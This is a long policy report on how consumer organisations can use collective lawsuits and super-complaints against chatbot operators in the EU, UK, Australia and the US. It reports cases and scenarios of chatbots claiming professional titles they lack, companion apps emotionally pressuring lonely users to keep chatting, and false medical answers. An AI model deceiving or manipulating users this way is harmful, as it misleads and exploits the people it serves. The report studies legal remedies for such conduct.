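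| How consumers join a redress claim | Opt-in through a public register, up to three weeks after the hearing ends | Opt-out for residents; normally opt-in for others | Opt-in |
| Limits on the group | Claims of at least 50 consumers may be affected, and the claims must be essentially similar | Not limited to consumers, but the claims must be similar enough and have a sufficient link to the country | Consumers only |

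The Dutch model is the most promising of the three for compensation, because a claim can cover millions of residents who have never heard of the case. Germany is better suited to injunctions over what a chatbot says, because its associations have long experience with injunctions and its courts have begun to rule on chatbots. Ireland matters because several large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, deal with European consumers through Irish companies. Irish courts can rule against these companies in their home country, but consumers have to sign up to the claim and Irish law largely bars outside funding.

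A German organisation can often sue an Irish company in a German court. The RAD leaves jurisdiction to existing EU rules, and the Court of Justice held in *Henkel* (2002) that a consumer association may seek an injunction in the place where the harm occurs. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Amazon* (2016), it held that the law of the country whose consumers are affected normally governs such a claim. Under the RAD, an action is "cross-border" only if the organisation sues outside the country that designated it. The foreign court must then accept the EU's list of qualified entities as proof of standing, although it may still examine whether the organisation's purpose justifies bringing the particular action.

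The organisation also has to sue the right company within a group. In the Snapchat case, vzbv sued the London subsidiary that supplied the app to German users, and the Landgericht Köln ruled against the subsidiary although its parent company is American. Choosing a defendant is harder under the AI Act because its duties fall mainly on the provider, and the Irish company that signs up users may not be the company that trained the model.

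### What Article 110 adds

Article 110 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, adds the Act to Annex I of the RAD (the full wording is in *Article 110*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act). Qualified entities can therefore use the procedures described above when a company breaks the Act, including asking a court to order disclosure of evidence.

Article 110 does not change the duties. A claimant who alleges manipulation under Article 5, for example, still has to show that it is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm, even though the RAD requires no proof of actual loss. Organisations also cannot yet rely on most of the duties for high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

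Article 110 helps even less with compensation, because the AI Act does not entitle individuals to damages. The Act lets them complain to an authority and, for some high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some damages claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Consumers seeking compensation therefore need a right from another law, such as the rules on product liability or digital content.

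### Does an AI Act duty protect consumers?

Annex I lists some laws only in part, such as a single chapter of the law on medical devices. It lists the AI Act as a whole, although many of the Act's articles concern matters such as the organisation of public authorities. The RAD's preamble, however, limits the directive to provisions "to the extent that those provisions protect the interests of consumers", and Article 2 requires a breach that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. A consumer organisation may therefore be unable to enforce every article, and should expect to justify each duty it relies on.

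German law has three tests for deciding whether private claimants can enforce a public duty:

- A *consumer protection law* under the Injunctions Act supports an injunction. The provision must serve to protect consumers, and a mere side effect is not enough.
- A *market-conduct rule* under the Act against Unfair Competition also supports an injunction, which competitors can seek too. The provision must be at least partly meant to regulate companies' behaviour in the market for the benefit of consumers or other market participants, and the breach must noticeably affect them.
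- A *protective law* under the Civil Code supports damages. The provision must aim to protect individuals, and a private claim must fit the system that lawmakers designed.

No court appears to have applied any of these tests to the AI Act yet. The Wettbewerbszentrale (2026), a German business-funded body that takes companies to court over unfair competition, published a guide to AI-generated content in July 2026 but did not say which cases it would formally challenge.

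The closest rulings concern the DSA. In the Bamberg case, the marketplace argued that the German list of consumer protection laws should not include the entire DSA, and that courts should enforce only provisions whose real purpose is to protect consumers. It pointed out that Article 38, on recommendations without profiling, applies only to very large platforms and aims at risks to society as a whole. It argued that exempting smaller platforms would make no sense if the article were meant to protect consumers.

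The court disagreed, holding that consumer protection is more than a side effect of Article 38 and of the DSA's rules on explaining recommendations, setting out terms and reporting illegal content. The organisation still lost its claim under Article 38, so showing that a duty protects consumers is not enough to prove a breach. In OLG Bamberg's *Endurteil v. 18.03.2026* (2026), another case about a platform's recommendations and reporting procedure, the same court ordered the company to pay all the costs. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in both cases.

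These rulings suggest how German courts might treat the main AI Act duties. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system is the easiest to enforce, because users receive the information directly, much as they do under the DSA's rules. Article 5's bans on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities also protect individuals. The Article 53 duty to keep technical documentation is a much weaker basis for a claim, because it mainly serves authorities.

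Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, would be the hardest duty to enforce this way. A developer would argue, as the marketplace did, that systemic risks concern society rather than consumers. The Bamberg court's response to that argument helps a claimant, but that case concerned Article 38 of the DSA, which gives users an option they can see and choose, whereas consumers never see a risk assessment. Article 88 also gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A claimant could answer that this excludes only national authorities and that Article 110 makes no exception for these duties. Both readings are plausible, so Article 55 would be a risky basis for a first case.

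Developers may also point to national legislation, such as Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which sets up market surveillance by public authorities. But public supervision does not necessarily exclude private claims. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaking an EU regulation on the quality of grapes, because such lawsuits make the regulation more effective.

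The Court's cases differ on whether EU product rules give individuals a right to damages. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, it held that EU rules on inspecting medical devices protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim damages from the inspection body. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it held that the rules on approving cars protect individual buyers, who must be able to get compensation for an illegal emissions device. German courts had rejected that view and had to change their position. The AI Act resembles both sets of rules because it also regulates products through technical requirements. A consumer organisation has a better chance of getting an injunction than damages, at least until the Court rules on the Act.

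### Suing over data without a mandate

The Court of Justice has already decided how far organisations can enforce the GDPR, which is also a public regulation with its own supervisory authorities. vzbv sued Facebook's owner, now Meta, over its App Center, where starting a game meant agreeing to share personal data with the game's maker. vzbv eventually won, although no user had given it a mandate to act on their behalf.

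In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (C-319/20, 2022), the Court ruled that a member state may allow such an action. The action can proceed if the data processing could affect the rights of identifiable people, whom the organisation may describe as a group. The organisation does not have to name a user or prove that the company violated a particular person's rights.

Meta then argued that failing to inform users properly was not a violation "as a result of the processing", which Article 80(2) of the GDPR requires for a representative action. The Court rejected this in its second ruling (C-757/22, 2024), because users must receive clear information about the purpose and recipients of their data by the time the company collects it. An organisation can therefore bring an action against a chatbot operator that hides what it does with users' conversations.

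Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows actions without a mandate from the people affected only for non-compensatory relief, such as an injunction. An organisation that wants damages under the GDPR needs that mandate. This restriction does not apply to claims under other laws, so an organisation seeking refunds for a misleading chatbot subscription would do better to rely on consumer law, even if the company also misused data.

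### Groups that an algorithm creates

Companies increasingly use AI to sort people into groups that have no name outside the software, such as people likely to miss a loan payment or spend compulsively. In 2026 the legal scholar Nikiforov argued on the blog Transformative Private Law that EU law gives such groups no proper route to compensation. Members may not know they belong to a group, and its membership can change whenever the system receives new data.

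Nikiforov argues that each of the three main laws misses part of the problem. The GDPR gives rights to people who can be identified from data. The Representative Actions Directive (RAD) protects consumers, so it excludes workers scored by an employer's software and welfare recipients flagged by a fraud detection system. The AI Act recognises risks to "groups of persons" but relies on the RAD for collective claims. An injunction can protect everyone affected, but compensation requires someone to identify the people who should receive it.

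Nikiforov wants member states to prefer opt-out systems, make it easier for an organisation to show public support, and group claimants by the harm they suffered. An Amsterdam appeal court has already accepted "likes" on a web page as evidence of support for a claim against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking, brought on behalf of about 10 million Dutch internet users.

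The appeal court in that case also allowed an opt-out action for GDPR damages to proceed, which raises doubts about Nikiforov's claim that seeking damages without a mandate is unlawful under the GDPR. The rulings on Facebook's App Center do not settle the disagreement, because vzbv sought an injunction, not damages.

Nikiforov calls the challenge "procedural as much as substantive", but the balance depends on the case:

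- *An employer's software wrongly labels job applicants as unreliable.* The applicants have rights under data protection and equality law, but the RAD doesn't cover them because they are not acting as consumers. This gap is mainly procedural, and the Dutch system, which is open to other groups, shows how to close it.
- *A company studies anonymous data and designs a product that harms a type of person.* If it never processes data about an identifiable person, it has not broken the GDPR. An opt-out system would be no help, because there may be no right to enforce.
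- *A companion app detects that some users are lonely and presses them to stay.* These users are consumers, they usually have accounts, and the company's records may show whom the app targeted. A court can therefore define the group. The larger difficulties are proving that the pressure was unlawful and finding a law that awards money for it.

The companion app is the most relevant example for consumer organisations. Most people who use a chatbot privately are consumers, so the Representative Actions Directive covers them. Better procedures would bring more of them into a claim, but lawmakers would first have to create a right to compensation for manipulation that causes no financial loss or recognised psychological injury.

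### A chatbot that poses as a therapist

A claim over a false professional title avoids many of these difficulties. If a paid companion app in Germany answered "yes" when users asked whether it was a licensed therapist, a consumer association could bring a case like the one Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify's chatbot had told visitors that the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, were specialists in plastic surgery. It also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

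The association first asks the chatbot plain questions and saves the answers. In the Hamm case, three answers from a single day were enough. The association did not have to show how often the chatbot gave them, because it was challenging specific false statements, not a general tendency. The questions should not push the chatbot towards a false answer, because the Hamm court did not decide whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes.

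The next step is a warning letter. Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent one a week after the answers, asking Aesthetify to promise not to repeat the statements, to accept a penalty if it did, and to pay 260 euros in costs. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then gave it new instructions and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, but the company refused to sign the promise. Under German law, a breach creates a presumption that the company will repeat it, and a technical fix does not normally remove that presumption. The maker of the therapist app would therefore have to sign as well as correct the app.

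If it refuses, the association can go directly to a higher regional court. Its main claim would be that the app misleads users about a central feature of the service. The association could add a claim under Article 50 of the AI Act, since a licensed therapist is normally human. The court could then decide whether consumer organisations can enforce the Act, but this claim would probably fail if the app clearly labels itself as AI. Losing part of a case also costs money. In the July Bamberg case, the organisation had to pay a third of the costs.

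The company would probably use the same defences as Aesthetify, which argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could have foreseen the answers and that the public knows chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm court rejected all three. It described the chatbot as a technical tool under Aesthetify's control and noted that Aesthetify had easily corrected it. The court also found that a question about doctors' qualifications was foreseeable, and that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people.

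This reasoning applies well to the therapist app, with two complications. First, users create the characters on some companion apps, so the company might present itself as a platform for other people's content. The dispute would then be about whether it took reasonable steps to prevent false titles. Second, the association has to choose whom to sue. Aesthetify was liable as the operator even though a contractor had built the chatbot, so the association should sue the app's maker rather than the developer of the underlying model. A developer that offers its own chatbot to consumers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is in the same position as Aesthetify.

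If the association wins, the court forbids the app to call itself a licensed therapist as it did in the saved chats. The court can fine the company up to 250,000 euros for each culpable violation. The company can appeal if the court allows it, as the Hamm court did. The association may have to provide security if it wants to enforce the order in the meantime. In Hamm, the security was 10,000 euros for each of the three prohibited statements. The Hamm court held its hearing 13 months after the chatbot gave its answers.

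Subscribers might then claim a refund or a lower price in a separate redress action, because the app lacked a quality it claimed to have. But the injunction would cover only the false title. If the app stopped calling itself a therapist but kept giving harmful advice to people in distress, the association would need a new claim based on a different legal duty.

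## What can a super-complaint achieve?

A consumer organisation can make a super-complaint about a chatbot's answers if it has evidence that they seriously harm consumers, even if no company has broken the law. This is useful because existing legal duties, which a lawsuit would depend on, cover some of the most worrying behaviour poorly.

### How the UK procedure works

Under section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, only a "designated consumer body" can make a super-complaint. A government minister designates these bodies, which must appear to represent consumers' interests. They include Which?, the advice charity Citizens Advice and the Campaign for Real Ale, which represents pub-goers. A charity that specialises in AI safety would have to apply for designation or persuade a designated body to complain.

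According to the official guide *What are super-complaints?* (2015), the market feature that causes the harm can be the market's structure or the conduct of one or more suppliers, so the behaviour of one company's chatbot could be enough for a super-complaint. The harm only has to appear significant, so the organisation must present a reasoned case but doesn't have to prove the harm as it would in court.

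The complaint normally goes to the CMA, but some sector regulators have the same duty to reply within 90 days in the markets they oversee. Similar laws cover financial services and payments. The guide lists these possible outcomes:

- enforcement under competition or consumer law
- voluntary changes agreed with the industry
- a market study, which examines how a market works
- a market investigation, a deeper inquiry that can end in binding orders for a whole industry
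- a recommendation to the government or another regulator
- a finding that the complaint needs no action or is unfounded

### What happened after earlier super-complaints

Payment protection insurance (PPI) promised to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it. In September 2005, Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), one of the CMA's predecessors. The OFT replied in December that it would study the market, and in February 2007 it referred the market to the Competition Commission, which could impose rules on the industry.

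The Commission decided in January 2009 to ban lenders from selling PPI at the same time as a loan. Barclays challenged the ban and won a ruling that made the Commission reconsider it. The Commission ordered the ban in March 2011, and it took effect in April 2012, six and a half years after the complaint.

Customers also received about £38 billion in compensation, but mostly through separate rules on how firms had to handle complaints about past sales. The Financial Services Authority, then the financial regulator, made these rules in 2010. It had started examining PPI sales on its own initiative in 2005, so the super-complaint deserves only part of the credit.

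The complaint about bank transfer fraud took even longer to produce a binding rule. Fraudsters were tricking people into sending them money, and banks usually had no duty to refund the victims because the customers had authorised the payments. Which? complained to the Payment Systems Regulator in September 2016. In December the regulator declined to make banks liable, saying it lacked the evidence, but began a programme of work with the industry.

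That work produced better data, including industry figures showing losses of £236 million in 2017. Banks introduced a voluntary refund code in May 2019 but applied it inconsistently. Parliament then required the regulator to make refunds compulsory. The rules took effect in October 2024, eight years after Which? first asked for a right to refunds, with a limit of £85,000 per claim.

Citizens Advice got a faster result with its September 2018 complaint about the "loyalty penalty", the higher prices that companies charge long-standing customers. From January 2022, a little over three years later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) stopped home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. The complaint also covered mobile phones, broadband, savings and mortgages, but the new rule did not apply to them.

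Some complaints fail. In July 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale complained about contracts that forced pub tenants to buy beer from the company that owned the pub. The Office of Fair Trading decided in October to take no action. The campaign challenged that decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, and the regulator agreed to consult again but reached the same conclusion a year later. Parliament eventually gave many tenants new rights in a code that took effect in 2016.

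Which? made a more recent complaint about home and travel insurance (Swift, September 2025, *Should insurers fear Which? super complaint?*). In response, the FCA promised in December to do more work on claims handling and on customers' understanding of their cover (Kenning, 2025, *FCA commits to expanded work in response to Which? super-complaint*). In *Why Which?'s super-complaint is a turning point for insurance* (Concha, 2025), Which?'s policy director welcomed the regulator's agreement. But the founder of the insurer Gigasure argued that the complaint had put undue strain on the travel insurance industry (Visavadia, 2026, *Gigasure founder slams Which? super-complaint*).

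The bank transfer case is the most encouraging precedent for complaints about AI outputs. Which? could not have won refunds by suing, because banks generally had no duty to pay them, but its complaint helped to create that duty. A complaint about false medical answers could similarly lead to a new rule, even if current consumer law doesn't cover them. But the bank transfer duty took eight years to arrive, and AI products change much faster than that, so a complaint should target a practice likely to survive several changes of model, such as rewarding a model for keeping users in conversation.

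### Super-complaints about online safety

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, handles a separate type of super-complaint under the Online Safety Act 2023. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 31 December 2025, and Ofcom opened the procedure the next day. No minister has to designate an organisation in advance. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) explains that an organisation must instead show that it:

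- represents users of regulated online services, the public or a particular group
- can act independently of the services that the Act regulates
- routinely makes a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety
- can be relied on to take account of Ofcom's guidance

The requirement for expertise could exclude groups that discover a new danger. In the consultation on the guidance, Which? pointed out that a charity for older people might notice a harm without having published anything on online safety, and that new organisations have had little time to build a record. Ofcom replied in its *Statement* (2026) that the law requires every applicant to meet all the criteria. Which? also wanted organisations to have a guaranteed chance to clarify their evidence before Ofcom rejects them.

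Ofcom assesses the eligibility of only the lead organisation in a joint complaint, so a small group that is good at testing models could join a complaint led by an established charity. An organisation that takes money from a technology company can still be eligible, but it must show that its governance keeps it independent. If Ofcom finds an organisation ineligible, it may still consider the problem outside the formal procedure.

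The complaint must concern a "material risk" of significant harm, a significant restriction of free expression or another significant adverse impact. Because a risk is enough, an organisation can complain before many people have been hurt. It must submit current, objective and relevant evidence that Ofcom can check. A complaint about a single service or provider must also explain why it is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. This makes it harder to complain about one small companion app than about a practice that several apps share.

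Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible. Ministers told Parliament that this falls to 15 days if Ofcom has found the organisation eligible in the past five years (Hansard, 2025). Ofcom then usually responds to an admissible complaint within 90 days, but it can pause this period if it needs more information.

No organisation appears to have made a super-complaint about AI to any UK regulator. Ofcom had received no online safety super-complaints on any subject by 16 July 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter answering a member of the public.

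### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

An online safety super-complaint has to concern a regulated service, and many chatbots are not regulated. Lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside it entirely if three things are true:

1. Users can interact only with the chatbot, and not with each other.
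2. The chatbot does not search multiple websites or databases to answer.
3. It cannot generate pornographic content.

A general chatbot that searches the web is likely to be covered, but a companion app that only holds private conversations may not be. An app where users publish characters for others to talk to is probably covered because it lets users share content.

The Act can cover a service without covering everything the service generates. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its Grok chatbot to create and share sexualised images of real people. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act's main safety duties apply to content that users share or find through a search, but not to what a chatbot writes in a private conversation without searching the web.

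The government wants to close part of this gap. On 8 December 2026 it opened a consultation on bringing more AI services under the Act, using a power from the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to. The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from DCMS, the department responsible.

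Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their services producing illegal content. Illegal content includes content that encourages suicide, but not normally a false answer about an eye disease or a plea to keep chatting. Whether organisations could make super-complaints about the newly covered services would depend on how ministers write the regulations.

### A complaint about companion chatbots

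Which? would need several kinds of evidence to support a super-complaint that companion apps use emotional pressure to stop people from leaving. If the CMA received the complaint on 1 March 2027, it would have to publish its response by 30 May.

The complaint should show the size of the market by identifying the main apps, their prices and their UK users, including children. The companion service Novi had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users when Ofcom began investigating its age checks in January 2026, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom's *Safety technology* page reports that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots of some kind, and that some turn to them for companionship. These figures show that the subject matters, but they don't measure how many people use apps that pressure them.

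Which? could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test using UK accounts and the versions that UK customers currently have. It already has some experience testing chatbots' answers to consumer questions.

Harm would be the weakest part of the complaint, because the farewell test measured only short delays. Which? would need evidence of harms such as lost sleep, unwanted subscriptions or worsening loneliness among people who have used the apps for months. It could collect diaries and payment records from volunteers and compare users of apps that apply pressure with users of apps that don't. That comparison could still mislead, because lonely people may be more likely to choose certain apps.

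Section 11 is about markets, so the complaint should explain why users don't solve the problem by switching to a better app. Customers cannot tell before signing up how an app will behave after months of conversation. By then, leaving may feel like ending a relationship, and the new app won't know anything the user told the old one. App makers may also earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a reason to pressure users to stay.

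The CMA would almost certainly have to answer this complaint, since it already applies consumer law to AI products. In a statement on the UK launch of Meta's AI agent Muse, the CMA (2026) said it had been working closely with Ofcom and the data protection and financial regulators on such agents. The CMA can fine companies itself, and by October 2026 it had opened 20 investigations under its new consumer powers (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). It could open another against the worst apps, or begin a market study if the problem affected the whole industry.

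Ofcom would have to answer a separate online safety super-complaint only if the apps were regulated services, which can depend on something incidental. In the Novi case, Ofcom could investigate a companion app because of the duty to keep children away from pornography, not because of the app's effect on users' emotions. Ofcom could still help, because it is conducting its own research on chatbots (Ofcom, *Transparency notice*, 2026).

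If Which? also found that the apps encouraged self-harm, it should consider making that a separate complaint. The danger is more serious and Ofcom may soon have clear powers over it, whereas emotional pressure will probably remain a matter for the CMA. A combined complaint would make it easier for each regulator to leave the difficult parts to the other.

### Australia's designated complaints

Australia introduced a similar procedure in May 2024. It lets three organisations send a "designated complaint" to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). They are the consumer group CHOICE, the Consumer Action Law Centre and a body that represents small businesses, and each may make only one complaint in 12 months. The ACCC must respond publicly within 90 days and say what further action it will take, if any.

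The Consumer Action Law Centre made the first complaint on 20 March 2025, about salespeople who approach consumers uninvited, according to Mallesons' *You've got mail*. The ACCC agreed to review the practice in detail, which the centre welcomed in the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Designated Complaint* pages. CHOICE followed in May with a complaint about energy plans that promised savings but offered poor value. The ACCC decided to investigate whether retailers were misleading customers, but left confusing plan names and bill messages to energy regulators' reviews.

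CHOICE had less success with its complaint about sellers on online marketplaces. *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ACCC declined to investigate the sellers, while the Treasury took charge of reforming the marketplaces' duties. A complaint about a chatbot could end the same way if the government were already preparing an AI law, because the ACCC may decline to act when another process is likely to deal with the problem.

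The Australian test is narrower than the British one because a designated complaint must relate to a potential breach of Australia's competition and consumer law, or to the ACCC's powers or functions under it. An organisation complaining about a chatbot's false medical answers would have to explain the connection with consumer law at the start, whereas in the UK it could begin with the harm. Because of the annual limit, CHOICE would also have to give up a complaint about energy or groceries to make one about AI.

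### Complaints with a weaker right to an answer

The EU has no general equivalent of the super-complaint. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether companies comply with the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require any reply to be public.

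Article 85 is also a poor route for complaints about the general-purpose models behind popular chatbots, because the Commission supervises their providers. Article 89 gives companies that build on these models, but not consumer organisations, a right to complain to the Commission's AI Office. Consumer organisations can still write to the office, but it may ignore them.

Consumer organisations authorised by a member state or the Commission can also send alerts to the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, through which national authorities act together against companies that break EU consumer law. An alert can reach authorities across the EU at once, but the regulation governing the network expressly allows them to take no action.

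| Procedure | Who can use it | What the regulator owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| UK super-complaint under section 11 | Designated consumer bodies | A public response with reasons within 90 days |
| UK online safety super-complaint | Organisations that meet Ofcom's eligibility criteria | A published response, usually within 90 days |
| Australian designated complaint | Three designated bodies | A public response within 90 days |
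| AI Act complaint under Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | To take the complaint into account |
| Alert to the EU consumer network | Authorised bodies, including consumer organisations | No duty to act on the alert |

Ordinary complaints to Ofcom are even weaker than super-complaints. Woodhouse (2026) explains in *The Online Safety Act* that Ofcom cannot resolve or respond to individual complaints, although it uses them to judge whether services protect their users. A parent who reports a dangerous chatbot may therefore add to Ofcom's evidence without learning what it did with the report.

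### What a duty to answer is worth

A duty to answer prevents a regulator from ignoring a problem indefinitely. It also produces a document that journalists can quote and members of parliament can question the regulator about. The complainant can ask a court to check whether the regulator's reasons are lawful. Such a challenge can lead the regulator to reconsider without changing the outcome, as in the Campaign for Real Ale's case, where the regulator rejected the complaint a second time.

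The duty is most useful when the regulator has suitable powers but has not noticed the problem or has given it low priority. It is less useful when the regulator is reluctant to use its powers. Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped develop the Online Safety Act, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". In the same session, recorded in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the law professor Lorna Woods said that Ofcom had focused on measures the Act specifically mentions.

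If Woods is right, a super-complaint about chatbots should ask the regulator for a specific action and name the power that allows it. A regulator would find it harder to give a vague answer to "investigate whether these five apps break the ban on aggressive practices" than to "make companion chatbots safer". A precise request also makes a refusal more useful. If the CMA replied that the law did not cover emotional pressure, Which? could show Parliament that reply as evidence of a gap in the law.

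A refusal can also weaken a later court case. The company could cite it as a sign that its product was acceptable, even if the regulator refused only because it lacked time or staff. An organisation with weak evidence of harm would do better to keep testing before it complains.

### Which?'s power to go to court

If a regulator refuses to act, Which? can ask a court for an enforcement order against a business that breaks certain consumer laws and harms the collective interests of UK consumers. Most designated bodies can't do this, but the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 names Which? (legally the Consumers' Association) as a private enforcer of consumer law. The court can order the business to stop, and a business that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court.

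The power resembles a qualified entity's right to seek an injunction in the EU, but Which? must notify the CMA before applying, and the CMA can direct that it or another enforcer bring the case instead. Which? has had such a power since 2005 but appears never to have obtained an order with it. The cost of losing may be one reason, and a super-complaint is a much cheaper way to put pressure on an industry.

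The power to go to court also requires a breach of the law, whereas a super-complaint does not. Which? could reasonably go to court over a companion app that poses as a licensed therapist, where the breach is fairly clear. A super-complaint would be the safer first step against an app that begs lonely users to stay. If the CMA then investigated, it could use its legal powers to demand internal documents that Which? cannot obtain by testing the app.

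## Can non-profit groups in the United States sue over AI behaviour?

US law has no general equivalent of the EU's qualified entities or the UK's designated consumer bodies. A non-profit group that wants to sue over a chatbot needs a court that will hear it and a law that allows it to sue. Federal courts are mostly closed to such groups. The local courts of the District of Columbia are unusually open to them, and California's courts will hear a group that has spent its own resources countering a company's conduct.

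### Why federal courts are mostly closed

The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court therefore requires a claimant to show a concrete injury, trace it to the defendant, and show that a court order would probably remedy it. Congress cannot remove these requirements by giving people a right to sue.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the agency had seen the false entry. Similarly, a federal court would probably not hear a claim over a chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice until the advice had hurt someone, although a claimant seeking an injunction can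 rely on a future injury if it is imminent.

An organisation can also sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them could sue alone. This suits a large membership group with members who use the chatbot, but many charities have no members.

Otherwise the organisation must show that it was itself injured. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a fair-housing group sue a property company that lied to Black people about vacant flats, because the lies interfered with the group's housing advice service. For decades, many lower courts let organisations sue over a practice if they had diverted resources to fight it. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on the abortion drug mifepristone largely ended that approach. A charity whose helpline staff received false information from a chatbot might still be able to sue.

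Paying customers can sue much more easily than non-profit groups, because a customer who receives less than an advertisement promised has lost money. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed over how Anthropic marketed the usage allowances of its most expensive Claude subscriptions. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading". However, the case is about Anthropic's advertising rather than anything Claude said.

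State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). A company can sometimes move a state case to federal court, but the federal court must send it back if the organisation lacks federal standing. If the company argues that the organisation suffered no injury, the case may therefore return to state court.

### The District of Columbia's consumer law

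The District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act (CPPA) has let private groups sue for the general public since 2000. In *Grayson v. AT&T* (2011), the District's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled that they still had to meet the federal injury test. The District's legislature responded in 2013 with new rules on who may sue:

- a consumer
- an individual who bought or received a product in order to test it
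- a non-profit organisation, for itself, its members or the general public, including over a product it obtained for testing
- a public interest organisation, on behalf of the interests of a consumer or a class of consumers

A public interest organisation is a non-profit that works at least partly to promote consumers' interests or rights. It does not need to have been injured itself to sue, but the consumers it represents must be able to sue themselves. It must also have a "sufficient nexus" to their interests, meaning a close enough connection to represent them properly.

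The CPPA covers practices even if they have misled nobody, and it gives people a right to truthful information about goods and services they buy, lease or receive in the District. The word "receive" helps in claims about chatbots, because many people use them without paying.

A companion app that claims to be a licensed therapist would be a good target for a lawsuit, because the Act specifically forbids a business to claim a status or certification it does not have. An organisation could collect the app's answers itself and sue, without finding a user who believed them. If it won, the court could order the company to stop making the claim and to pay the organisation's legal fees.

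False medical answers would be harder to sue over, as they are under the UCPD, because they don't describe the chatbot or anything else on sale. The organisation would have to argue that the company misrepresents how reliable its service is, and use the wrong answers as evidence.

### What the District's courts have decided

In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel* (2021), an animal welfare group challenged Hormel's "Natural Choice" advertising for meat, arguing that it misled shoppers about how Hormel treated animals and made its products. Hormel replied that an animal charity poorly represented people who eat meat. The Court of Appeals let the group sue because the group wanted those shoppers to have accurate information, and some of them also cared about animals. Consumer protection did not have to be the group's main purpose. A charity founded to reduce risks from AI could therefore qualify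 in the District of Columbia if it also worked for consumers, though it might not meet the EU's requirements for a qualified entity.

In *Center for Inquiry v. Walmart* (2022), a group that promotes science and scepticism objected that Walmart and the pharmacy chain CVS displayed homeopathic products alongside conventional medicines. The group had no relationship with specific shoppers, but the court held that a connection to shoppers' interests was enough for it to sue. The court also accepted that the arrangement of a shelf could mislead people without any false statement. An organisation could make a similar argument about a chatbot that presents invented medical claims and established facts in the same confident format.

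The court then set a limit in *Client Earth, et al. v. Washington Gas Light Company* (Easterly, 2025). ClientEarth and two other groups had sued Washington Gas over its statements, on its website and in customers' bills, about the environmental effects of natural gas. The court held that the groups could not sue a company regulated by the District's Public Service Commission, which supervises utilities.

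The Act's text only bars a government department from handling complaints against such companies. But in *Gomez* (2009) the court applied the department's limits to private lawsuits too, and a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier decision. In a separate opinion, Judge Easterly argued that *Gomez* was wrong and urged the full court to overturn it.

Most AI developers fall outside this exemption because they are not utilities. The exemption covers a utility's whole business, not just its regulated activities, so it would protect a gas company that put a misleading chatbot on its website, even if the utility regulator had no rules on chatbots. Other exemptions protect the professional services of lawyers and clergy, so a law firm's chatbot might also be exempt. The ruling matters beyond utilities because it means an organisation can sue only a business that consumers could sue themselves,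 a condition that companies now use in disputes about arbitration.

### NACA v. RentGrow

The CPPA case closest to AI so far concerns RentGrow, a company that screens prospective tenants for landlords. In October 2024 the National Association of Consumer Advocates (NACA), a non-profit that campaigns against abusive business practices, sued RentGrow and Yardi Systems. The companies had a contract with the District's public housing authority. NACA alleged that they gave landlords inaccurate and biased information, which affected whether people got a home and on what terms.

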